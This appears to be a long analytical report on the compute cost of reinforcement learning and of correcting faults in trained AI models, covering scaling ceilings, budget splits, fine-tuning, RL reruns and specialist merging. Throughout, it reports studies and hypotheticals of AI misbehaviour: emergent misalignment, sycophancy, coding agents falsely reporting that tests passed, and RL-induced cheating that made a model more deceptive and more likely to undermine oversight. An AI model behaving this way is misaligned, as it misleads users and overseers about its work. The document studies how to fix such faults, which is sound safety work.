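Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of the long run, and it closely predicted the second 50,000. They estimated a ceiling of 61% for their recipe, ScaleRL.

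Suppose a run with this ceiling starts at 21%, with C_mid at 10,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It reaches 41% after 10,000 GPU-hours, 57% after 100,000 and just under 61% after a million. The second tenfold increase takes another 900,000 GPU-hours and adds only about three percentage points, so more of the same training is a poor use of compute near the ceiling.

The ceiling applies to one model, one recipe and one set of problems, and developers can change all three. Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger models also had higher ceilings. Many other popular adjustments, such as changing the order of the problems, mostly affected how quickly a run approached its ceiling. A developer whose run has levelled off therefore has good reason to stop and spend the money on a better recipe, a larger model or harder tasks.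 Total spending on RL can keep growing even though each run eventually improves the model too little to justify its cost.

### Ord's argument that RL yields little per unit of compute

In October 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord argued that RL would soon become too expensive to scale much further. He began with OpenAI's charts of o1's scores on the AIME mathematics competition. Using 100 times as much compute to answer each question raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Ord concluded that RL needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute for the same gain, so going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much. OpenAI's chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

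Each generation from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Earlier estimates suggested that the same gain would take about 1,000 times as much compute per answer. Ord estimated that it would take 1,000,000 times as much RL, because RL needs twice as many tenfold increases. He linked this to how little a model learns from each rollout. Pretraining has a correct answer for every token, whereas RL may have one score for tens of thousands of tokens. Ord put RL's information per FLOP at less than a ten-thousandth of pretraining's.

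By his account, RL had delivered gains for little extra compute only because it started so small. If RL grows from 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, total training compute rises by about 9%. Once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5.

Some readers objected that RL does more than raise scores at a fixed answer length. They argued that it also raises the score at which longer thinking stops helping, so a strongly trained model with plenty of time can solve problems that a weaker one cannot solve at any length. Ord largely accepted this but argued that most of the benefit comes through longer answers, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model.

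In a more technical reply, one reader addressed the slope of the curve. If RL needed 10,000 times the compute of pretraining at every level, the curve would shift to the right without becoming flatter. The slope is worse only if RL becomes less efficient as it grows. Longer rollouts could be part of the reason. The responses of DeepSeek's R1 grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 during training, roughly in proportion to the number of steps. If length keeps growing that way, 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. The same reader guessed that RL needs 1.5 to 2 times as many tenfold increases in compute as pretraining, while Ord's figures imply three times as many. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute, rather than the million times implied by Ord's figures.

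Ord's estimate is very sensitive to such differences because each ratio goes into an exponent. He reads the o1 chart as showing a gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase in compute. Even at that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 4,300 times the compute, which he rounds up to 10,000. The data also come from one company's results on one competition. The arithmetic about parity is much more reliable because it does not depend on any benchmark.

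Progress since then fits his view of RL better than his expectation of a slowdown. Cotra and Denain found that pretraining, which he believed had stalled, sped up in early 2026, and several record-setting Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Better methods evidently account for much of this progress. This shows that developers could keep improving models without a millionfold increase in RL, though not that RL has become efficient.

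Another reply is that RL can teach skills that are scarce in ordinary text, such as working in a particular software environment. Even if RL should get only 5% of the compute for skills that both pretraining and RL can teach, a developer might still use 70% of its total compute on RL to teach the other skills. RL can therefore take a large share of the compute budget even if its returns per FLOP are low.

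### How to divide a budget between pretraining and RL

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the split directly, using chess because experiments on full language models would have cost too much. They pretrained models on the moves of human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of possible moves, and ran RL on chess puzzles. The model earned a reward of 1 only if it found every move of the solution. Across 36 combinations of pretraining and RL, they found this pattern:

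R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log10 C_RL − log10 C_ref)

R is the share of puzzles the model solves on its first attempt, and L is its pretraining loss. C_RL is the compute used for RL, and C_ref is a fixed reference level of 10^20 FLOP. When C_RL equals C_ref, the second term is zero, so f(L) is the expected score at that level. The function g gives the gain from each tenfold increase in RL compute. It grows with the number of pretraining tokens, T, and to a lesser extent with the number of parameters, N. More pretraining therefore raises the model's score after a given amount of RL and makes it improve faster as RL continues.

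With a small compute budget, it was best to use nearly all of it for pretraining, because RL achieved little with a weak model. As the budget grew, further pretraining brought smaller gains, and RL's best share rose from 5% to 32% of FLOP for a model with 20 million parameters. When Shen and colleagues used the formula to simulate larger budgets, the best share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million.

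The direction of this result probably carries over to language models better than the percentages do. Shen and colleagues partially checked this by training a language model with 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and saving it at 14 points. As with chess, lower pretraining loss predicted better results after RL, and longer pretraining went with faster improvement. But they did not search for the best split there. Their largest simulated budget was 10^21 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of a 10^26 FLOP run. Chess is also one narrow skill, while commercial models learn thousands.

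Extending the formula to larger amounts of RL is also a problem, because it adds the same gain for every tenfold increase without limit, whereas the sigmoid that Khatri and colleagues fitted levels off. Shen and colleagues derived the formula as an approximation to the middle of such a curve, and they caution against applying it where scores are close to their limit. A developer near the ceiling on its current tasks should give RL a smaller share than the formula gives, unless it has harder tasks to add.

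The best split also depends on the goal. When models had 16 attempts at each puzzle and needed only one success, RL hardly helped the larger ones, and extra pretraining often helped more. Shen and colleagues also measured cost in FLOP. If RL runs at a third of pretraining's utilization, as in the earlier cost example, an RL share of 28% of the FLOP takes up 54% of the GPU-hours, so a developer minimizing its bill would choose less RL than one minimizing FLOP.

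### Why the share has to level off

RL's share can rise quickly only while it is small. In this example, pretraining stays at 100 units while RL grows tenfold at each step:

| RL | Total | RL's share | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | 1% | – |
| 10 | 110 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 50% | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 91% | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 99% | 9.2 times |

A developer can fit the first two increases in reinforcement learning (RL) into its existing budget. For the last increase, it needs about nine times as many processors to do ten times as much RL, and RL's share of compute barely rises.

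Growth in RL compute equals growth in total compute multiplied by growth in RL's share of it. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training's share of compute at Anthropic and OpenAI rose elevenfold, to 55%, over eleven quarters. At You's growth rates, total compute spending rose 20- to 45-fold over the same period. Together, these figures imply that spending on post-training compute rose 220- to 500-fold, or about seven- to tenfold a year.

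That pace cannot last, because a 55% share cannot double without passing 100%, and long before then the companies would have to stop serving customers and pretraining new models. Once the share stops rising, post-training can grow only as fast as the total, which at You's rates is three- to fourfold a year. A tenfold increase would then take 20 to 25 months. Falling chip prices would shorten that time somewhat, because each dollar would buy more compute.

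If the SemiAnalysis estimate is roughly right, most of the increase in post-training's share of compute has already happened. The total amount of compute and the cost of the largest runs can still grow very fast.

### Savings from better methods

Developers also keep finding ways to do the same training with less compute. Yao and He made their weight updates about eleven times faster by rewriting software for one particular model. To speed up generation, they added a small component that guesses several tokens ahead and had the full model check the guesses together, which yielded 2.55 tokens per pass. Microsoft AI starts its runs with a limit of 8,000 tokens per rollout and raises it in stages to 128,000, so the model doesn't write very long answers before it can make use of them. Training a model on another model's outputs can also replace some RL.

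Multiplying all these gains together would overstate the savings. Yao and He started with software poorly suited to their model and sped up only the learner. If generation takes 80% of a job's processor time, even an infinitely fast learner saves no more than 20%. Many other methods target the same idle time. *TAILROLL* (2026) combines two ways of handling slow rollouts and shortens a training step by 22% at a limit of 16,000 tokens, and BatchGen cuts rollout time by 5% to 10%. An already asynchronous system would probably gain less from either.

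Longer tasks can also cancel efficiency gains. The coding limit of 131,072 tokens is about nine times the mathematics limit of 14,336, an increase that would cancel three doublings in efficiency. Models are growing as well. Microsoft's RL system now supports a model with three trillion parameters, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Develops Rocket AI Framework To Train Advanced Models Independently*. That is three times as many as MAI-Thinking-1 has.

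How much these savings lower a developer's costs therefore depends on which model it is training. Suppose that each year efficiency doubles and the developer's compute budget grows fourfold. Repeating the $281 million RL run from the earlier example would cost about $70 million two years later, and its share of the budget would be 64 times smaller. But a developer that corrects its newest model pays current prices for rollouts that are usually the longest it has ever run.

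## Estimating what one correction costs

The second premise of the argument is that a deep correction requires repeating much of a model's training. Whether this is true depends on the fault. For a hypothetical frontier model, correcting a coding agent that misreports its work would cost about $2,700 in computing time if one short fine-tune were enough, and about $375 million if the developer had to start again from pretraining. Experiments show that small corrections work on a fairly wide range of faults, but often fix them only partly. The expensive options matter most for faults that the model learned through reinforcement learning (RL).

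### Four ways to retrain a model

The cheapest way to change a model's weights is a short fine-tune from the current checkpoint. The developer collects a few hundred or a few thousand examples of the right behavior and trains the finished model on them, which reuses all the earlier training. This suits faults where the model is already capable of the right behavior and good examples are easy to write, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief when the model can produce the right answer.

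An added RL stage also starts from the current checkpoint and reuses all the earlier training. The model attempts new tasks, and a grader scores the behavior that the developer wants to change. This costs more because the model has to produce many rollouts and someone has to build the tasks and the grader. An RL stage suits faults that appear only after a long series of actions. For example, if an agent falsely reports its results at the end of a three-hour coding session, its earlier decisions led to that situation, and examples written in advance would cover few of the situations it could reach.

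To rerun RL, the developer returns to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, changes the reward or the tasks that caused it, and repeats the training from there. Pretraining doesn't have to be repeated, and usually neither does supervised fine-tuning. The cost depends on how far back the developer has to go. If the fault appeared in the last tenth of the run, repeating that tenth may be enough. The model also has to relearn everything else it learned after the checkpoint. Kaplan lists writing code, solving science problems and being honest among the things that RL teaches.

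The most expensive option is to pretrain a new model and repeat all of the post-training. The developer can reuse its datasets, tasks, graders and software, but not the old model's weights. This option suits faults that come from the pretraining data and return after every attempt to train them away. In practice, a developer would usually wait to fix such a fault until it wanted a new base model for other reasons, when the correction would add very little to the cost.

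### What a short fine-tune can fix

The most striking evidence that corrections can be cheap comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) first deliberately made GPT-4o misbehave by fine-tuning it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then gave malicious or unethical answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. Training on bad advice in other subjects produced it too. A version trained on incorrect car-repair advice, when asked for quick ways to make money, listed robbing a bank first.

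To reverse the damage, the researchers trained the insecure-code model on correct code for 35 steps of four examples each. That is 140 examples, although the paper gives 120 in one place and 200 in another. On a test of 44 prompts, the share of misaligned answers fell to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous response. Training on correct health advice, a different subject, worked almost as well, reducing the share to 0.5%.

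Wang and colleagues explain this with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. One feature was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and it became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the misaligned models. The bad examples therefore seem to have pushed GPT-4o toward a character it had learned in pretraining, rather than teaching it many separate bad habits. That would explain why a small correction was enough.

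*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and traced them to recurring stories about villains and domination in pretraining text. Adjusting single features brought misaligned models back to nearly their original rates of misbehavior. This method, called steering, changes the model's activity while it runs but leaves the weights unchanged, so it is not a deep correction. Still, the result suggests that fixing a fault rooted in pretraining may not require new pretraining.

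Not every fault will probably be this easy to fix. The researchers had created this one with a small dataset shortly before removing it. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviors had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on correct code. The general malice was easier to remove than the specific habit that had caused it, but a developer whose agent misreports its work needs to remove the specific habit. Wang and colleagues warn that their results do not show that light fine-tuning can fix all misaligned behavior.

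In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) worked on ten faults that open models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters already had, including deception, sycophancy and inventing claims that a source does not support. AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed and tested training methods. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip, which costs about $1 at $2 per GPU-hour. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

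The size of the improvement matters as much as its price. Chen and colleagues measure it as the share of the possible gain that a method achieves:

share of gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

In two runs on sycophancy where the agents had all their tools, the best methods closed an average of 23% and 29% of the gap across several tests. Closing that much of the gap on a single test would raise a score of 40% to between 54% and 58%. This is a real improvement, but most of the sycophancy remains. A developer could probably do better by training for longer than half an hour and using a stronger model to write examples, neither of which the study's rules allowed.

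Finding a good fix also costs far more than applying it. The best method for each fault was selected from roughly 150 attempts. At half a GPU-hour each, those attempts took about 75 GPU-hours, or $150. Five agents working for up to 48 hours at $4 an hour each add as much as $960. The total, which excludes the compute for testing each attempt, is about a thousand times the price of the winning training run. That is still very little money for a 2-billion-parameter model, but a developer that budgets only for the attempt that works will underestimate the bill for a large model.

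Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a model of commercial size. They had Claude Sonnet 5 prepare training data for an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best one used only around 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of its behavior in simulated conversations, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training. The early checkpoint had already received some alignment training, so the 65% score can't be attributed to the 2,400 examples alone. The audit covered only the ten faults that the data targeted.

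Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive RL on other tasks, which is the study's most important gap for incremental corrections. This may not matter if a developer applies a fix at the end of training and then ships the model, but the fault could return if the developer applies the fix halfway through and continues with RL.

### Adding RL to a heavily trained model

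Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) is evidence that a model can still learn from further RL even after extensive RL. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 by running more RL on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and had already undergone a lot of RL for coding. The additional training raised the model's score from 44.2% to 50.0% on the coding benchmark FrontierCode and from 68.5% to 73.0% on another, DeepSWE.

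The added training also changed what the model was rewarded for. Cognition subtracted a penalty for expensive work:

reward = success − λ × cost

Success is 1 or 0, and λ sets how heavily cost counts. Cognition used a different λ for each effort level that users can select, and trained all the levels in one run. A developer could use the same approach for false reports by subtracting a penalty whenever the agent's summary contradicts the record of what it did.

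Cognition also describes correcting a behavioral fault in its previous model, SWE-1.7, which users complained explored too much and overthought simple tasks. SWE-1.7 typically took 48 steps before it started changing code, while SWE-2 at medium effort takes 18. However, Cognition changed the base model as well as the training, and it credits much of the improvement to the new model's better judgment about which parts of a project matter. The comparison therefore doesn't show that adding an RL stage to SWE-1.7 would have fixed the problem.

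An added stage can also take a lot of preparation. For SWE-2, Cognition tripled its number of RL environments (sets of tasks with the software that runs and grades them). It also used earlier checkpoints of SWE-2 to find and fix weaknesses in the graders. A cost estimate based only on GPU-hours leaves out much of this work.

### Faults that RL produces

Some faults exist because training rewarded them, sometimes unintentionally. Gnani's model, discussed earlier, learned during RL to answer Indian-language questions in English. None of the rewards explicitly scored the language of an answer, but Raj and colleagues found that English answers earned 0.17 more reward on average, almost entirely because of two sets of tasks, on structured output and workplace tools. Fine-tuning on Indian-language answers would work against the habit, but more RL with the same rewards would probably bring it back.

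Flawed rewards cause problems at leading developers too. Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that defective ones contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Repairing a defective environment takes little compute, but retraining a model without the defect, if necessary, takes far more.

After Gnani's released run, the model's score on a test of following instructions in Indian languages fell from 40.5 to 33.1. In the unreleased rerun with a language reward, it rose to 60.0. But the rerun model lost 5.4 points on English tasks, compared with 1.7 for the released version, and began making only one tool call per turn. The team had changed several things at once, so the language reward may not account for all of the improvement.

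The team also tried repairing a fault after RL had finished. In another experiment, it added an RL stage in which a judge model scored responses for helpfulness. The trained model improved at knowledge questions and coding, but it started putting short answers in full sentences, which lowered its scores on tests that expect only the answer. It also often copied the original text when it was supposed to translate it into English.

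To repair this, Raj and colleagues used on-policy distillation. The damaged model wrote responses to about 30,000 prompts, and the team trained it to bring its next-token probabilities at every position closer to those of the version saved before the judge training. None of the prompts asked for translation or for extracting an answer from a passage, yet the model recovered 81% of what it had lost across six tests. It kept all of its gain on one broad knowledge test and about three quarters of its gains in code and mathematics, but its score on Indian-language school mathematics fell by 4.8 points.

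Averaging the weights of the damaged model and its predecessor requires no training, but it recovered only 41% of the lost performance on extracting answers, compared with 84% for distillation.

So a developer can at least partly train away a fault that RL produced without repeating the RL. It was easier here because the team had a recent checkpoint without the fault to use as a teacher, and because in question answering the model still found the right information and the fault mostly affected how it presented the answers.

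False reports by a coding agent could be harder to correct for two reasons. If the agent began misreporting early in RL, any checkpoint without the fault would also lack most of the skills the agent learned later, so it would make a poor teacher. And if the agent earned some of its reward by cheating on tasks, the dishonesty might be part of how it learned to work.

Wang and colleagues' study gives reason to worry about this second possibility. They used RL to train a model in a way that led it to cheat on real coding problems. It gave no misaligned answers on the standard 44-prompt test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more likely to undermine human oversight. A developer that relied on the standard test would have missed the fault. They tested their quick repair on a model damaged by supervised fine-tuning, so it is an open question whether a couple of hundred examples would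 also repair a model that had learned to cheat through RL.

The cause of a fault is therefore only a rough guide to what it costs to fix. A short fine-tune is worth trying even when RL caused the fault. Rerunning RL is hard to avoid when the model learned the fault during RL along with skills the developer wants to keep, and the developer can't remove the fault and keep those skills through further training or by returning to a saved checkpoint.

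### Pricing one fault at all four levels

Suppose a developer finds that its coding agent sometimes reports that all tests pass when it has run none. The agent is the hypothetical model from the earlier cost example, trained with 10^26 FLOP split evenly between pretraining and RL. Every figure in this list is an assumption:

- The model uses 200 billion parameters for each token.
- Chips, prices and utilization are the same as in that example, with fine-tuning at pretraining's 30% and text generation at RL's 10%.
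- The fine-tune uses 10,000 coding sessions with accurate reports. Each is 20,000 tokens long, and the developer trains on them twice. The model writes four candidate sessions for each one that the developer keeps.
- The added RL stage has 2,000 updates, with 1,024 rollouts of 50,000 tokens for each.
- The RL rerun repeats the whole RL run.
- The prices leave out staff, human-written data, testing and failed attempts.

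Fine-tuning on 400 million tokens, at about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, takes 4.8 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 450 GPU-hours. Generating the 800 million tokens of candidate sessions, at about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, takes only 3.2 × 10^20 FLOP but about 900 GPU-hours. The whole correction takes about 1,350 GPU-hours.

If the agent stops lying about tests but starts claiming to have read documentation it never opened, the examples were too narrow. The developer could then add an RL stage in which a grader compares every claim in the agent's report with the log of its actions. The rollouts would total about 102 billion tokens. At 8 FLOP per parameter per token for generation and training together, that is 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, or 460,000 GPU-hours.

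The developer might then discover that graders in the original run had favored confident reports whether or not they were true, and that the added stage had only taught the agent to hide its false claims better. It would then have to correct the graders and repeat the RL. If the new agent still invented test results, and the developer traced this to the pretraining data, it would have to start again from pretraining.

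| Correction | GPU-hours | Price | Share of the model's original training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short fine-tune | 1,350 | $2,700 | 0.0007% |
| Added RL stage | 460,000 | $920,000 | 0.25% |
| Rerun of all RL | 140 million | $281 million | 75% |
| New pretrained model and all post-training | 187 million | $375 million | 100% |

The largest jump in dollars is between adding an RL stage and rerunning RL in full, which costs about 300 times as much. Repeating pretraining as well adds only a third to the cost of the full RL rerun. The second premise is true only for faults that require at least a full RL rerun to fix.

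The jump is less sharp than the table suggests, because the middle prices are the least certain. An added stage might need ten times as many rollouts and three attempts to get right, which would cost about $28 million. Repeating only the last tenth of the original RL would also cost about $28 million. The fine-tune would still be a minor expense if the developer needed 50 attempts, about as many as Claude Sonnet 5 made on the Opus checkpoint, because they would cost $135,000 in total.

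For the two cheaper corrections, testing could easily cost more than training. At $2 per GPU-hour, OpenAI's jailbreak search for GPT-5.6 would cost $1.4 million, though OpenAI measured the search in hours of older chips, which would cost less. A developer also has to check that the correction has not damaged the model's other abilities.

### Comparing the prices with a leading developer's budget

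Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or about $109 million a day, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, the cost of the most expensive correction in the table equals three and a half days of spending, the RL rerun a little over two and a half days, and the added RL stage about 12 minutes.

RL can therefore account for 75% of the cost of training a model and still cost less than 3% of one quarter's spending to repeat. Even a full RL rerun every month would cost about $840 million a quarter, or 8% of spending. A company would want a good reason for such a serious expense, but one of Anthropic's size could afford it. Anthropic could not have done so a few years ago. It spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, so the $375 million correction would have taken 87% of that year's compute spending.

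Much of the $10 billion goes to serving customers, so a budget for developing models is a fairer comparison. Using figures reported by The Information, Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, of which $4.1 billion, or 42%, went to training. If the same share applied to the $10 billion, the company would have had $4.2 billion for training in the quarter, and the most expensive correction would cost 9% of that. OpenAI's spending is on a similar scale. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which averages $12.5 billion a quarter.

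These comparisons depend heavily on the size of the model. Many of the Claude models released in 2026 took "considerably less" than the 10^26 FLOP in the example, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by backslashN, so corrections to them would cost less than the table shows. But under the same assumptions, retraining a model that took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, Vladimir Nesov's guess for Fable 5, would cost about $1.1 billion, or 11% of the quarter's spending.

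Nesov also expects Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run to use around 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. At the prices in the example, that would cost $2.8 billion, and an equal amount of RL would add $8.4 billion. Repeating both would cost more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in the third quarter. Newer chips would lower the price considerably, and nobody outside the company knows whether it plans that much RL. Still, repeating all the training of the largest models could be too expensive even for a leading developer.

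Time may be a tighter limit than money. The RL rerun takes 140 million GPU-hours, so it would occupy 100,000 chips for 58 days, during which they could not train the next model or run experiments for it. A company that can easily pay for a rerun may still decide that a single fault does not justify the delay.

The comparison is quite different for small developers and depends on whose model they are correcting. Gnani, which started from a model Nvidia had pretrained, could repeat its RL and supervised fine-tuning for about $36,000. Repeating its continued pretraining as well would bring the total to about $106,000. A company that could afford to train such a model once can probably afford to repeat part of the training.

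A small developer that adapts a frontier-sized model has fewer choices. With $50 million a year for compute, it could easily afford the fine-tune in the table. The added RL stage would take 1.8% of its annual budget, compared with about 0.002% of Anthropic's at the current rate, but the full RL rerun would cost more than five times that budget. If Kimi K3 had learned a fault during Moonshot's RL, then even with enough money, Cognition could not repeat that training without Moonshot's tasks, graders and an earlier checkpoint. It would have to remove the fault with further training or wait for Moonshot to release a better model.

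## Training specialists separately and merging them

Rerunning all of a frontier model's reinforcement learning (RL) is expensive partly because the model learns every skill in the same run. If the coding rewards are faulty, the developer has to repeat the training on mathematics and office work as well. In 2026 several developers began training a separate specialist model for each domain, then merging the specialists into one model by on-policy distillation, in which the merged model writes its own responses and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for each token. If only one specialist has a fault, the developer may be able to retrain that one and repeat the merge.

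### From one base model to many specialists

The recipe comes from the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) by the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. Xiaomi wanted to avoid a "see-saw" effect, in which training that improves one skill makes others worse. It first fine-tuned a base model on millions of examples of conversation, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. It then trained specialists in domains such as search, coding, tool use, mathematics and safety, mostly by RL. Finally, a single student model learned from all the specialists.

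DeepSeek used a similar method for V4, which it released as a preview on April 24, 2026. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, with 49 billion active per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. DeepSeek had also trained specialists for the previous model, V3.2, but then added a mixed RL stage, in which one model trained on tasks from different domains together. For V4, it replaced that stage entirely with distillation from more than ten specialists, according to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Each specialist had its own fine-tuning and RL, whereas Xiaomi began with one fine-tuning stage for all domains. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort.

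Other developers have since adopted the recipe. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten specialists, according to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), and *Micius-Flash* (2026) describes an engineering model that learned from four. None of these accounts comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it is unclear how much the recipe affects the cost of correcting those two companies' models.

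### Two teachers and one token

During the merge, DeepSeek adjusts the student's weights, θ, to make this quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = w₁ × D(π_θ ‖ π_E1) + w₂ × D(π_θ ‖ π_E2) + … + w_N × D(π_θ ‖ π_EN)

- π_θ is the set of probabilities that the student gives to each possible next token.
- π_E1 to π_EN are the probabilities that the N specialists give, after the same preceding text.
- w₁ to w_N are weights that the developer sets according to each specialist's importance.
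- D is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. For one token, it is the sum, over all possible tokens, of the student's probability × ln(student's probability ÷ specialist's probability).

Suppose a coding agent has finished a task without running any tests and is writing its report. After "Tests:", it can write "passed" or "skipped", and the student gives each a 50% probability. The coding specialist was trained with graders that scored confident reports higher, so it gives "passed" 90%. An honesty specialist gives "passed" 20%.

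- Distance from the coding specialist: 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 0.51
- Distance from the honesty specialist: 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.2) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.22

If each specialist has a weight of one half, L is about 0.37. No student can match two teachers that disagree, so the student can lower L only to 0.35, by raising the probability of "passed" to 60%. The merged model would therefore lie slightly more often than the student did before. Raising the honesty specialist's weight to three quarters would lower the probability of "passed" to 38%.

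Developers mostly avoid this kind of averaging by sending each task to the relevant specialist. In *Micius-Flash*, for example, only one teacher supervises each attempt. The false report comes at the end of a coding task, so the coding specialist would set the target and the honesty specialist would have no influence. The student would move toward writing "passed" 90% of the time.

Xiaomi's version scores only the token that the student actually wrote, and can add an ordinary RL reward:

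advantage = ln(specialist's probability ÷ student's probability) + α × advantage from the task's outcome

If the student writes "passed", the coding specialist contributes ln(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about +0.59, which makes the word more likely next time. The developer sets α to control how much the outcome counts. DeepSeek considered scoring single tokens too noisy, so it compares the probabilities of every token in its vocabulary of more than 100,000. To save memory, it stores each specialist's last internal layer and recalculates the probabilities when needed. It also loads specialists from shared storage only when they have text to grade, so the number of specialists is not a serious constraint.

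### What the merge costs

Neither DeepSeek's account of V4's post-training nor Xiaomi's report gives GPU-hours or FLOP for the specialists or the merge. Xiaomi's coding RL used about 120,000 environments, which gives a rough idea of scale. DeepSeek's figure for V3.2, over 10% of the cost of pretraining, covers all of post-training and predates the new merge.

The most useful public comparisons date from 2025 and involve small models. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published that October, cites Alibaba's results from training Qwen3, its family of open models. Alibaba started with a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. But the distillation relied on a stronger model that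 Alibaba had already trained, and the 1,800 GPU-hours exclude that training.

An experiment by Thinking Machines Lab is closer to what happens in a merge. The company trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics by RL, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the original model. The copy reached its teacher's score in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. The copy's updates were also smaller and used shorter responses, so the company estimates that distillation took 50 to 100 times less compute. It attributes the difference to RL using most of its compute to search for strategies that work, whereas a student can learn the final strategy without repeating the search. The search still has to be done once, and this estimate also leaves out the compute it takes.

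Distillation takes less compute than RL overall because every token has its own target, so the student needs far fewer tokens. Each token takes more compute, about 10 FLOP per parameter compared with 8 for RL, because a teacher of the same size also has to process it. The student can also learn from unfinished rollouts, which avoids some of the waiting for slow ones.

Neither comparison involved several specialists, long agent tasks or a model close to V4-Pro's size. Combining ten sets of skills could take many more updates than copying one, so I would not assume that a frontier merge takes only a hundredth as much compute as the RL used to train the specialists.

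### Retraining one specialist

To correct a fault in one domain, a developer would retrain that specialist, repeat the merge and test the merged model. If all the specialists cost the same to train, the computing cost before testing is:

cost ÷ cost of all RL = k ÷ n + m

Here n is the number of specialists, k is how many need retraining, and m is the merge's cost as a share of the total RL cost. The table applies the formula to the hypothetical frontier model from earlier sections, whose RL costs $281 million, and assumes that the developer divides that RL equally among ten specialists. Merge costs of 1% and 10% roughly match the two comparisons from 2025. The 50% column is a pessimistic guess.

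| Specialists to retrain | Merge costs 1% of RL | Merge costs 10% | Merge costs 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, merge only | $3 million | $28 million | $141 million |
| One | $31 million | $56 million | $169 million |
| Three | $87 million | $112 million | $225 million |
| All ten | $284 million | $309 million | $422 million |

If one specialist is faulty and the merge takes 1% to 10% as much compute as a full rerun of mixed RL, the correction takes between a ninth and a fifth as much compute as that rerun. On 100,000 chips, it would take 6 to 12 days instead of 58, if retraining and merging could both use all the chips efficiently. Training more and smaller specialists would help only up to a point, because the developer has to redo the merge however small the specialist is.

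Ten specialists might need more RL in total than one mixed run, although the comparison assumes they don't. Xiaomi found that RL on coding tasks also improved its model at mathematics, general reasoning and other kinds of agent work. Specialists trained separately can't benefit from each other's training in this way until they are merged, so a developer may spend compute teaching the same general skill several times.

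However, a developer may not have to repeat all of a specialist's training. It could continue from the specialist's latest checkpoint with corrected rewards, as in the added RL stage priced earlier at about $920,000. The merge would then account for most of the cost, unless the developer could shorten that too. For example, it could start the merge from the released model, using the corrected specialist as the teacher for coding tasks and a frozen copy of the released model as the teacher for everything else.

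Developers have already used parts of this shortcut. Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 includes a frozen copy of the student among its teachers to limit unwanted changes, according to *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026). Thinking Machines Lab used an earlier version of a model to repair a newer one. Training on a mix of company documents and chat data had lowered the newer model's instruction-following score from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the earlier version brought it back to 83%, and the score on questions about the documents rose from 36% to 41%. But this was a small model recovering a skill it had recently lost, and removing a habit that a frontier model learned early in RL could be much harder.

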